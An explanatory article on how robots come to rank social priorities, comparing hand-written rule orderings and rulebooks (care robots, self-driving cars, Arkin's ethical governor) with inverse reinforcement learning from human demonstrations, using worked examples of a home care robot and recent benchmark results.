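# Hand-written priority rules and learned social preferences in robots

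## What it means for a robot to have social priorities

A robot that works among people has social priorities in the sense that its software determines whose needs it serves first and what it gives up to serve them. The topic belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to build moral considerations into machines' decisions, and to value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people value. In people, a social preference is one that gives weight to what happens to others, such as a preference for helping someone even when it means giving something up. A robot has no comfort of its own to give up, so its sacrifice is usually to leave another task undone or another person waiting.

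Engineers can write a robot's social priorities by hand, or they can have the robot infer them from what people do and say. How much a robot could learn by inference alone is an open question, partly because "alone" can mean several things.

### One robot, three demands

Suppose a wheeled robot is halfway through tidying newspapers and shoes from the living-room floor of an 82-year-old man's flat. At eight in the evening, just as his blood-pressure tablet is due, its microphones pick up a thud from the bathroom. The thud may be a fall or just a shampoo bottle, and the robot can do only one thing at a time.

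Whatever the robot takes into account has to reach it as a feature, a measurable aspect of the situation: whether somebody is lying on the floor unattended, how many minutes late the tablet is, how many objects are lying about. A reward function turns such features into a number. Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, a plain-language introduction, writes it as $R(s,a,s')$: it takes the situation before an action, the action, and the situation afterwards, and returns a positive number as a reward or a negative one as a punishment. The machine tries to make the total over time as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less:

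$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each situation. For example, "After a thud, go and look" is part of a policy. The reward function scores what happens, so two robots with the same reward function may need different policies if one has legs and the other has wheels.

Some invented numbers show how a reward function can produce a ranking. Suppose it subtracts 100 points for every minute a person lies on the floor unattended, 2 for every minute the tablet is late, and 0.1 a minute for each of the six objects on the living-room floor. If the robot's software estimates a 5% chance that the thud was a fall, ignoring it loses an average of 5 points a minute, compared with 2 for the tablet and 0.6 for the mess. If all three jobs take equally long (and leaving γ aside), the robot gets the best total by starting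 with the job that loses the most points per minute of delay, so it goes to the bathroom. If the chance of a fall is 1%, ignoring the thud loses an average of only 1 point a minute, so the tablet comes first, even though nobody wrote a rule ranking it above the thud.

### Writing the ranking down, or inferring it

A designer who wants the robot to check the bathroom first, however unlikely a fall is, can write a priority rule, an instruction fixed in advance that determines which of two competing considerations takes precedence. Rules form a lexicographic order when a lower one counts only if all the higher ones are tied, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Someone still has to choose some numbers, such as how loud a thud must be to count as a possible fall.

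*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype robot with written rules. The robot, from the ALMI project, supports a home user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. If it detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree to the call. If the smoke alarm sounds, it must call within two minutes. At mealtimes, it must tell the user within ten minutes, or remind them later if they are busy. If the smoke alarm sounds while a fallen user is refusing help, the smoke rule takes priority and the robot makes the call.

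The second method starts from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of human actions that a machine learns from. Suppose the man's daughter is visiting on an evening like the one above. She hears the thud, puts down the pill box, goes to the bathroom, comes back, gives her father his tablet and leaves the newspapers where they are. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses records like this to infer a reward function that would explain them.

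How much a learner can learn from one evening depends on its prior, which is how likely it assumes each possible set of preferences to be before it observes anything. Three demands can be ranked in six orders. A learner that starts with all six equally likely has a lot to work out from one recorded evening. If its prior already favours the orders that put avoiding injury above punctuality, the same evening mostly confirms what it assumed.

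Researchers often call the two methods top-down and bottom-up. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020) takes these terms from earlier work by Allen, Smit and Wallach and lists difficulties with each method. Written rules make behaviour predictable, but they can be hard to rank by importance, and ranking them assumes that the designers have thought of every relevant rule beforehand. Learning systems may learn the wrong rule. They also need consistently labelled data, and someone has to describe the right properties of that data in a form the machine can process.

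### Where design enters a learning system

That requirement about data properties blurs the line between hand-written and learned priorities, since a designer has to describe the properties. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, place existing methods on a continuum from fully hard-coded to entirely learned. A robot's position on it depends on at least five choices that people make before the first demonstration.

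- What the machine senses. An early version of ALMI's fall rule forbade the emergency call whenever the person did not agree to it, and an unconscious person cannot agree to anything. As Calinescu and colleagues explain, the repair took more than new wording. The robot needed a new ability, to ask "Are you okay?" and check for a response. A learner without that ability couldn't pick up the distinction from any number of demonstrations.
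- Which features it has. The team behind *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) crowd-sourced a list of the features that people see as morally relevant, to make the list less arbitrary. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns both how to measure each value and how different agents rank them, but it starts from a set of value labels that somebody has already identified.
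- Its prior, which can make one ranking almost certain at the outset or rule another out.
- Its model of human choice. *The Concept of Criticality in AI Safety* (2022) counts it as a major weakness of conventional IRL that the learner assumes the human behaves optimally. If the daughter forgets the tablet one evening, a learner built on that assumption has to conclude that the tablet mattered little to her. One that allows for lapses concludes much less.
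- Its limits on action. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) discusses a proposal by Arnold and co-workers to impose ethical rules as constraints on what a machine learns from observation. The robot might learn from the daughter how to divide its time, for instance, and still be unable to hand out a second tablet.

A robot's social priorities may also depend on whom it watches. In Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026), Sharmita Dey, a robotics researcher at ETH Zurich, argues for teaching a robot through controlled experiences before releasing it into the world, with people supervising the data it takes in. The people who choose those experiences influence the robot's priorities.

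These choices can determine the result no matter how good the demonstrations are. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) simulated a caregiving robot that should give care if and only if the person's most recent signal was consent. In each time step, the person had a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it. The learner's representation of the situation included only three facts: whether the robot had just given care, whether the person was currently giving consent, and whether the person was currently withdrawing it. The researchers generated 30 demonstrations of the correct behaviour, each 30 steps long, ran a standard IRL algorithm on them, and repeated this process 500 times. In every trial, the trained robot acted wrongly in 30% to 70% of time steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the person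 wanted. The robot had two possible actions, so choosing at random would be wrong about half the time.

Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to memory, since the right action depends on the last signal and the robot's representation of the situation doesn't include it. That explanation may be incomplete. A robot that repeated its previous action until a new signal arrived would behave correctly, and the previous action is one of the three facts in the representation. But the learner had one feature for each of the six possible states. If the reward depends only on the state, the same action is better whatever the person last signalled. On either explanation, the fault lies in the set-up, and more demonstrations would not have fixed it.

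Rule-based robots can also have learned components. ALMI's developers suggest using deep-learning perception to judge whether a fallen user has responded, and describe training the robot on examples of situations that comply with the rules and situations that break them. A trained network may therefore determine what counts as a refusal under the hand-written rule "call emergency support unless the user refuses".

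### What "on its own" would have to mean

The question of whether a robot could work out its social priorities on its own therefore has at least three parts, and the evidence bears on each separately: whether a machine can infer priorities at all, how quickly it can do so, and how much somebody must build in first.

When the question is only whether a robot can learn a social ranking on its own, "on its own" should mean that nobody states the ranking to the robot or trains it on the correct answer, and that the robot applies the ranking in situations it has not seen. Without the second condition, it is hard to tell success from mimicry. A robot that goes to the bathroom after every thud may have learned that injuries come first, or only to associate thuds with the bathroom. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) raises this as a general problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because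 an agent may appear to act morally while it remains hard to know precisely what it has learned. The remedy is to test the robot again in a changed scene, for example with the noise coming from the kitchen or with a neighbour on the floor instead of the father.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test for social rules and opens with the example of a care robot in a home full of unwritten expectations. In the test, an AI model controls a newcomer to a simulated café or shop, laid out as a grid, where the other occupants are subject to a hidden rule. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a visible red mark. After 200 steps, the newcomer must run two errands in new situations without breaking it. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the study, succeeded in 55.3% of episodes on the layout it knew and 51.3% on unfamiliar ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.0%, but 90.7% when the researchers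 told it the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the rule rather than following it. The best human attempts at each rule averaged 88%, which shows that people can solve the task but not how well a typical person does. The test uses arbitrary rules in a tidy simulation where every violation draws an immediate public penalty. A care robot in a real flat would face messier conditions, and ranking a man's safety against his medicine is a different task from learning such rules.

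The same robot can seem to learn quickly or slowly depending on whether one counts evenings, single decisions or corrections, and on what it had already learned. In the NormGym experiments, the stronger models' beliefs about the rule improved mostly within the first 50 steps, then levelled off short of full accuracy although evidence kept arriving. But these models had already trained on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about how people treat one another. A claim that a robot learned its priorities on its own from ten evenings is therefore also a claim about all its earlier training data.

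Every learner comes with some answer to each of the five design choices, but a robot can still learn a ranking "on its own" if the built-in part does not already contain it. Designers can easily build the ranking in without noticing. Kasenberg and colleagues consider the obvious fix to their consent experiment, adding the person's last signal to what the robot tracks, and reply that knowing in advance which piece of history will matter is virtually the same as knowing the norm. (They concede that their own alternative, which infers explicit rules instead of rewards, also relies on someone supplying the morally relevant signals.) A reasonable check is to ask whether the same machine would have learned the opposite ranking from people with the opposite priorities. If it would have put the fall first whatever it saw, its designers chose that priority. Li and colleagues guard against a related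 problem by making their rules arbitrary, such as queueing in a zigzag, so that a model has little chance of passing by recalling customs it already knows.

The three answers can differ. A robot might correctly infer the daughter's ranking from three evenings only because an engineer had given it exactly three features. A report that mentions the three evenings but not the three features leaves out an important part of the result.

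### Robots in homes in 2026

A robot is already doing part of the work in the example. A university laboratory in Durham, New Hampshire, is testing a wheeled robot, the Stretch 4, in the apartment of a couple with disabilities. According to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), it rolls out several times a day to prompt the husband, who has dementia, to exercise, eat lunch or drink water, and it helps with medication reminders. Reminders that come one at a time require little ranking, but a robot that also does the housework has more to rank. A company in Wuhan has announced a free trial of 100 humanoid housekeepers in ordinary households. According to People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial*, one couple who wrote in about it, both 75, hoped for a robot that would do the chores, remind them to take their medicine and chat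 with them.

In the Nautilus interview, Dey lists several unsolved problems, including how robots can learn norms across cultures and contexts, cope with unfamiliar human behaviour, and adapt without breaching safety constraints. She adds that data on physical interaction with people is tedious to collect, whereas language models could draw on the internet. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) reviews evidence that robots often reflect assumptions about personal distance, ways of speaking and social roles from the place where they were built. It cites an experiment in which American and Chinese participants differed in how much they wanted a robot to do unprompted, and another study in which people's individual cultural values predicted their social inclusion of robots better than nationality did. A default for each country would therefore presumably still suit many households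 badly.

Adapting to a user can also conflict with safety. Calinescu and colleagues want engineers to verify that a robot complies with its rules before anyone deploys it, but a particular user's preferences may be unknown until the robot is in the home. They list adjusting to those preferences while keeping the formal guarantees as an open challenge. If the robot in the flat learns after a month that the old man hates anyone checking on him in the bathroom, and it stops going in, it is no longer behaving as its engineers verified.

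## How hand-written priority rules decide what a robot does

Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots a ranked list of rules in the 1942 short story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others.

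In Asimov's story, a robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch selenium from a pool on Mercury but ends up running in circles around it. The order was given casually, which weakens the Second Law (obedience). Speedy was expensive, so its makers strengthened the Third (self-preservation), and at a certain distance from the danger the two laws cancel out. A strict ranking would have sent Speedy to the pool, because an order outranks self-preservation however casually someone gives it. Speedy behaves more as if it were adding up weighted drives. Engineers can also use either a strict ranking or a weighted sum, and the two can lead to opposite decisions from the same sensor readings.

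### From a sensor reading to a choice

Suppose the robot in the old man's flat can mop the kitchen floor now (option X) or in an hour, when he is usually in front of the television (option Y).

The robot first senses where the man is, what time it is, and how much of the floor it has to wet. Its software then translates these readings into the terms of the rules. Cameras don't measure harm directly, so someone has to define harm for this job as the probability that the man slips and falls, and then write or train the code that estimates it. Next, the robot scores each option against each rule. For example, the risk of harm might be 0.010 for X and 0.009 for Y (he sometimes gets up during a programme), and the delay 0 minutes for X and 60 for Y. Finally, the robot compares the scores in order of priority.

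To define that comparison, number the rules from 1, the most important, to $m$, and let $r_i(x)$ be option $x$'s score on rule $i$, where lower is better. In a lexicographic order, $x$ beats $y$ if there is some rule $k$ for which

$$r_k(x) < r_k(y) \quad\text{and}\quad r_i(x) = r_i(y)\ \text{ for all } i < k.$$

Harm is rule 1, and 0.009 is less than 0.010, so the robot waits. It would also wait a week.

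A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

$$C(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, r_i(x).$$

With 1,000 penalty points per unit of risk and 1 point per minute, X gets 10 points and Y gets 9 + 60 = 69, so the robot mops now.

Both methods have awkward consequences. Under a strict order, the delay rule hardly ever affects the choice, because two estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal, and a tiny error in the risk estimate can decide what the robot does. Asimov's First Law has the same problem if taken literally. A robot could nearly always do something to make some human slightly safer, and that would take priority over any order to fetch a cup of coffee. The weighted sum would accept an increase of up to 6 percentage points in the risk of a fall to get the mopping done an hour sooner.

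A designer who dislikes that result can raise the weight on risk. Above 60,000 points per unit of risk, the weighted sum also favors Y, but a longer delay or a smaller difference in risk would reverse the result. A weighted sum can reproduce a strict order exactly only if differences on the important rules have a minimum size and scores on the lesser rules have a maximum. Scores that record only whether a vehicle broke a rule meet both conditions. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving systems, describes a measure of this kind, in which a rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. Four ranked rules get weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds more to the score than breaking the other three together. Because the measure records only whether a rule was broken, a slight violation counts as much as a grave one.

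### Adding a tolerance

A tolerance threshold makes a strict order less extreme. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a limit $\gamma$ and counts only the risk above it. If $q(x)$ is the risk of option $x$, its score is

$$e(x) = \max\{q(x) - \gamma,\ 0\}.$$

With a limit of 0.010, both mopping plans score zero on harm, so the delay rule breaks the tie and the robot mops now. With a limit of 0.0095, X is over the limit and Y is under it, so the robot waits. With a limit of 0.005, both are over it, but Y by less, so the robot still waits. The robot's choice changes exactly where the limit reaches X's risk. Choosing the limit is therefore as much a value judgement as choosing a weight. A limit also means that a tiny difference in risk can change what the robot does. If X's risk were 0.0101 and the limit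 were 0.010, the robot would wait an hour.

It might seem more natural to ignore small differences between options instead of small risks. That can produce preferences that run in a circle. Suppose the robot treats two risks as equal when they are less than 0.0015 apart, and add a third plan to a similar pair:

- A: risk 0.009, delay 60 minutes
- B: risk 0.010, delay 30 minutes
- C: risk 0.011, no delay

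The robot prefers B to A because it treats their risks as equal and B is quicker. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But the risks of A and C differ by 0.002, which is enough for the robot to prefer A as the safer option. Each option therefore loses to another, and the robot has no best option. Wongpiromsarn proves that fixed thresholds cannot create such a loop.

### Rulebooks

The thresholds extend an earlier format called a rulebook. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed it at the self-driving car company nuTonomy and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero if the car complies with the rule and higher for worse violations.

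Censi and colleagues pay most attention to what should happen when the car has to break a rule. If a speed-limit rule outputs 1 whenever the car exceeds 45 km/h, a car that can't get below 45 has no reason to slow down. Multiplying the time spent over the limit by the size of the excess gives it a reason. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Grading violations by severity matters a great deal when the rules are strictly ranked. If every available path ends in a crash and the collision rule only outputs 0 or 1, all the paths tie on the top-ranked rule, and a comfort rule could determine which crash the car chooses.

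Rules about sequences of events can have degrees too. Kasenberg and colleagues wrote their caregiving robot's consent rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. Half of it reads

$$G\big(\text{consent given} \rightarrow (X\,\text{care given})\ U\ \text{consent withdrawn}\big),$$

where $G$ means "always", $X$ "at the next time step" and $U$ "until". Their measure of violation is the smallest number of time steps that one would have to delete from the record for the rest to comply, with later steps counting for less. Ignoring a refusal for ten minutes is therefore worse than ignoring it for one.

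A rulebook also need not rank every pair of rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better. When all the rules are ranked in a single order, this reduces to the lexicographic order. When two rules have no ranking between them, some pairs of outcomes can't be compared, and the car may choose either one. For example, if a stopped vehicle blocks the lane, the car can squeeze past inside its lane or cross the line to leave more room, and a rulebook that doesn't rank clearance against lane-keeping permits both. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings in nuTonomy's planning software. The planned path crossed the line when clearance ranked higher, and stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle when lane-keeping did.

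In another of their tests, the ranking determined which vehicle the car hit. The car was doing 9.5 metres per second when, in the software's model of the road, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the oncoming lane. It could not brake in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, because that gave it more distance to brake and a gentler impact. When collisions that would be the car's fault ranked above collisions caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side. This was the harder crash by the software's measure, so the ranking put avoiding blame above reducing the impact. Censi and colleagues argue that such priorities should be set in national and global regulations after public debate, not by engineers.

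Even an agreed ranking of rules leaves much of a robot's behaviour undecided. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane, which ranks above traffic flow and passenger comfort, but those last two are not ranked against each other.

| Plan | Chance of hitting someone | Impact score (speed squared) | Metres out of lane | Traffic-flow score | Discomfort score |
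|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | none | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move 1 m sideways | 0 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. The car keeps going if the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision. Otherwise, it moves sideways if the designer tolerates a metre's departure from the lane, and brakes to a stop if not. The car can also slow gently, if the designer instead judges plans by their worst possible impact, accepts a score of 175 but not 225, and tolerates no departure from the lane. That would be a strange setting, since it treats hitting a pedestrian at 13 metres per second as acceptable. Any of the four plans can come out best under the same ranking, so publishing a robot's priorities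 without its thresholds would tell people rather little about what it will do.

### A separate check with a veto

Rules can also filter the output of another system. In work published from 2007 onwards, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" that would do this for armed military robots. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an action, and the governor checks any proposed use of lethal force against constraints from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if no constraint forbids it and at least one requires it. Later work by Shim and Arkin, which Kasenberg and colleagues mention, applies the idea to guiding people instead of weapons.

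A governor can check a proposed action without information about how it was produced, so engineers can put one behind a planner they don't fully understand, including a learned one. It is also a much smaller program to check than the whole robot's software. But a veto only helps if doing nothing is safe. Holding fire usually is, but inaction is often unsafe for a car at speed or a care robot when a man is lying on the floor. Asimov's First Law covers inaction for the same reason. Censi and colleagues leave forbidden outcomes out of their format because, they argue, a machine with only terrible options must still take the least terrible one.

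### Ranked rules on simulated roads

Recent tests show that a strict priority order is hard to keep while a vehicle is moving. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built at TORC Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. The controller sorts nine families of driving rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Ten times a second, it plans the next three seconds of driving.

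A strict order would require the controller to solve one optimisation problem per tier in each of those cycles, fixing the result for safety before moving on to regulation. Hajieghrary and colleagues considered this too slow, so they used a weighted sum of penalties that weights the top tier 100 million times as heavily as the bottom one. They acknowledge that this only biases the car towards the right priorities. A large enough gain in comfort could still outweigh a small loss of safety, and because the penalties grow with the square of the violation, very small violations add almost nothing to the sum.

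They ran the controller in simulation on 150 scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo and compared it with a replay of what the human driver had done. Averaged over 16 safety and regulatory rules, the controller's compliance was practically the same as the human's, at 0.04 percentage points lower. But it was 2.9 points lower than the human's on keeping off surfaces that a car can't cross, 2.3 lower on speed limits and 2.1 lower on staying within the drivable area, mostly because of the hardest scenes. The simulator gave the controller perfect knowledge of its surroundings. With no time limit, the slowest calculation took 5.74 seconds. With a limit of 90 milliseconds, the slowest took 104 milliseconds, but about 12% of the calculations stopped early and returned the best plan found so far.

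A strict order of rules may still be workable if an approximate answer is good enough. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes an algorithm that starts with the highest-priority rule, discards policies that cannot be the best on that rule, and applies the next rule to those that remain. If it runs out of computing time, it returns a policy and, for each rule, a guaranteed bound on how far that policy falls short of the best remaining one. The guarantee depends on knowing in advance how sharply risk can change when the policy changes slightly. One can calculate this for a benchmark formula but would have to guess it for a kitchen with an 82-year-old in it.

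### What written rules do well

People can read a written rule, argue about it and change it. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that this is part of behaving ethically among people, who expect reasons as well as good conduct. A robot in a queue should be able to explain that it is waiting for a ticket and that this is how queues work. If a robot has only learned a pattern of behaviour from examples, its engineers have trouble tracing a mistake to its source and may have no specific thing to correct.

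TORC's controller also records in every cycle how far it departed from each written rule. It exceeded its limit on straying from the planned route in about 17% of time steps, and came closer than its safe distance to other road users in 2.5%. Engineers can use such a log to check whether the car relaxes its rules in the intended order. They can also easily test the rules by swapping two of them, rerunning the same scene and seeing what changes, as Censi and colleagues did with clearance and lane-keeping.

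Engineers can sometimes also prove which plans the rules will favor. Wongpiromsarn shows, for example, that if at least one available plan keeps every rule within its threshold, then the plans that count as best are exactly those that do so. Such a proof covers only the scores, so if the software underestimates the chance that the old man will slip, he may fall even though the theorem holds.

### Where they fail, and what defenders reply

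An old complaint about rules for robots is that their scores don't match events. A robot needs a measurement to stand in for a concept like "harm", and that measurement is often crude. The kinetic energy transferred to human bodies is a sensible measure of harm in car crashes, but it is zero for a missed blood-pressure tablet. TORC's rule about keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead measures distance from centre to centre in every direction, so at 15 metres per second it applies to any tracked vehicle within 22.5 metres, including one directly behind. The controller also represents each of the other vehicles as a single disc, which covers long vehicles poorly.

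Even with good sensors, the formula for scoring violations can change which behaviour ranks higher. Chang and colleagues score clearance from other vehicles by the single worst moment, but also try adding up all the violations. Both formulas are reasonable readings of "keep your distance". Suppose one car comes 0.5 metres too close once, and another comes 0.2 metres too close at five separate moments. The second car scores better by the worst moment (0.2 against 0.5), but the first scores better by the total (0.5 against 1.0).

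Defenders of written rules reply that somebody has to connect a learned reward function's features to the sensors too. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that deep learning could make this connection for rules as well, though they admit that this may make the system harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues compare their formulas with people's preferences between recorded drives and report good agreement. This seems a better reply than pointing out that learned reward functions have the same problem, because the comparison can expose a bad formula.

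Unforeseen cases are harder to handle. If no rule covers a consideration, the robot gives it no weight. Twelve of the 25 rules that Hajieghrary and colleagues used to grade their controller, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at pedestrian crossings, have no term of their own in its calculations. The controller still scored well on some of them, either because the situation seldom arose or because obeying other rules happened to produce the right behaviour. The researchers count this as a limitation and do not claim that the design ensures the right behaviour in these cases.

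A robot with graded rules can still choose an action in situations that nobody imagined, because it can score any outcome and pick the least bad. This helps when familiar things combine in a new way, such as a scooter rider falling in front of a car, but not when the situation involves a kind of harm that no rule mentions. Another safeguard is to look for surprises before the public meets them. Chang and colleagues rebuild near-accidents from real collision reports and generate many variations of each, to find scenes in which a driving system breaks an important rule to satisfy a lesser one. They cite a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which put comfort above staying on the correct side of the road.

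Arnold and colleagues also discuss a broader criticism from Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, that explicit rules are too rigid to apply across many settings. They reply that a norm is looser than a fixed routine. For example, a robot can attend to someone in pain by calling a nurse or by holding their hand. A system that only copies actions would treat these as contradictory, but a single written norm covers both. This is a fair point about norms as people understand them, though a robot still needs a test for whether it has attended to someone, which raises the measurement problem again.

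Exceptions also accumulate. In 2019, nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare cases such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups. Home robots accumulate exceptions too, on a smaller scale. ALMI's smoke-alarm rule, for example, is already an exception to an exception.

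Censi and colleagues reply that a rulebook can grow in an orderly way. A company can write one base rulebook for all countries and add local rules to it. They prove that three kinds of edit never reverse a strict preference the rulebook already implies: adding a rule at the bottom, ranking two rules that had no ranking between them, and merging rules of equal rank into one score. They would also let the car learn some lower-level details from local driving, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle, but would rank hand-written safety rules above them. Other engineers give a robot a constitution in ordinary language, or infer rules from cases people have already judged.

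The proof is useful for adding a new courtesy, such as one toward farm animals, because it can go at the bottom of the order. Exceptions are harder to add. A new exception usually has to override an existing rule, so it must rank above that rule, and Censi and colleagues warn that adding a rule anywhere except the bottom can upset the existing order. For example, an engineer who discovers that an unconscious man cannot agree to an emergency call has to change a rule near the top and then recheck every rule below it.

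## How a machine infers priorities from behaviour

Engineers can have a robot infer a ranking of priorities from what people do, instead of writing one by hand and rechecking it after every exception. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward.

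### Guess, predict, compare, revise

The search runs in a loop. In the earlier example, the daughter checked the bathroom first, then handed over the tablet, and left the newspapers on the floor. Suppose the learner's first guess is that she loses 1 point for every minute the thud goes unexplained, 2 for every minute the tablet is late and 0.6 for every minute the newspapers stay on the floor. If the jobs take equally long, a person with those priorities would hand over the tablet first, then check the bathroom, then tidy the newspapers.

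The daughter checked the bathroom first, so the learner raises the penalty for the thud to 3. The new prediction puts the first two jobs in the right order but still shows her tidying afterwards. She didn't tidy, so the learner lowers the penalty for the newspapers until picking them up is no longer worth the effort. The prediction now matches the recording, so the loop stops.

Most of the computing goes into the predictions. For every guess at the penalties, the learner has to solve a planning problem to work out what a sensible person would do in this flat. It therefore needs a model of the flat, including how long it takes to walk to the bathroom. A penalty of 30 for the thud would have fitted the evening's behaviour as well as 3 did, and this kind of ambiguity limits every method of inferring values from behaviour.

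### Copying actions compared with inferring rewards

A simpler way to use the recording is to copy it. In behavioural cloning, a learner trains on pairs of situations and actions until it reproduces what the person did. This requires neither a reward function nor a model of the flat, and it can work well in situations close to the recorded ones. The Stanford lecture notes *Imitation Learning* explain that it tends to fail when a small error takes the learner somewhere the person never went, where it has no example to follow, so its errors compound. One remedy is to ask the person what they would have done in each situation the learner reaches, but this requires someone to be available to answer.

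An inferred reward can carry over to a new situation because it concerns outcomes rather than movements. If the thud comes from the kitchen, the copied action "turn left into the bathroom" is wrong. A robot that has learned a heavy penalty for every minute a possible fall goes unchecked can plan a route to the kitchen, and can go around a step that the daughter would have climbed. The Stanford notes give a similar example about driving across a city. A system that copies actions memorises where the driver turned right, which doesn't help at intersections the driver never visited. An IRL system might infer that the driver prefers roads without stop signs, and it can look for such roads anywhere.

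An inferred reward carries over to new situations only if its features do. If the designers had given the learner the feature "minutes until someone enters the bathroom" instead of "minutes until someone checks on a possible fall", the inferred reward would still fit the behaviour observed that evening perfectly. But it would send the robot to the wrong room if the next possible fall were in another room.

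### The first algorithms

In 1998, Stuart Russell defined the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. He and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The paper identifies which reward functions would make a given behaviour optimal and describes three ways of finding one.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a way of training a machine from demonstrations. They remark that although they can drive competently, they could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of a situation and $w$ their weights. The long-run value of a policy $\pi$ is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where

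$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

is the total of each feature that the policy produces on average, with later amounts counting for less. In the flat, these totals might be the minutes that a possible fall goes unchecked and the minutes that a tablet is late.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It looks for the weights under which the human beats every policy tried so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy that is optimal for those weights, and repeats. It stops when no weights give the human a margin of more than some small amount $\varepsilon$. At that point, some mixture of the policies has totals within $\varepsilon$ of the human's, and

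$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_{\text{human}}| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_{\text{human}}\| \le \varepsilon$$

for any weights with $\|w\| \le 1$. The machine therefore does almost as well as the human by the human's own standards, whatever those are.

Abbeel and Ng point out that an algorithm can match a person's totals without finding that person's true reward function. That is convenient for imitating a driver on the same kind of road, but the guarantee applies to the environment of the demonstrations. The reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour was that it would work elsewhere. A robot that has matched the daughter's totals with the wrong weights could still behave badly in a different flat.

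### Allowing for mistakes

People don't always do what is best by their own standards. Most later work handles this with a noisy-rationality model, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

$$P(a \mid s, w) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_w(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_w(s,a')\big)}$$

Here $Q_w(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ under the weights $w$, including later rewards. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is very large they almost never make a mistake. In between, the more value a mistake would lose, the less often they make it.

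Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined this formula with Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior probability for each possible set of weights and multiplies it by how likely those weights made the observed actions:

$$P(w \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(w) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, w)$$

It ends up with a probability for every candidate instead of a single answer.

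Suppose a neighbour can help the old man carry his shopping upstairs. Helping reduces her comfort by 1 unit and increases his by 2. If $w$ is the weight she puts on his welfare, helping is worth $-1 + 2w$ to her and not helping is worth 0. The robot assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of two values, $w = 0.2$ and $w = 0.8$. Helping is worth $-0.6$ to her at the first value and $+0.6$ at the second.

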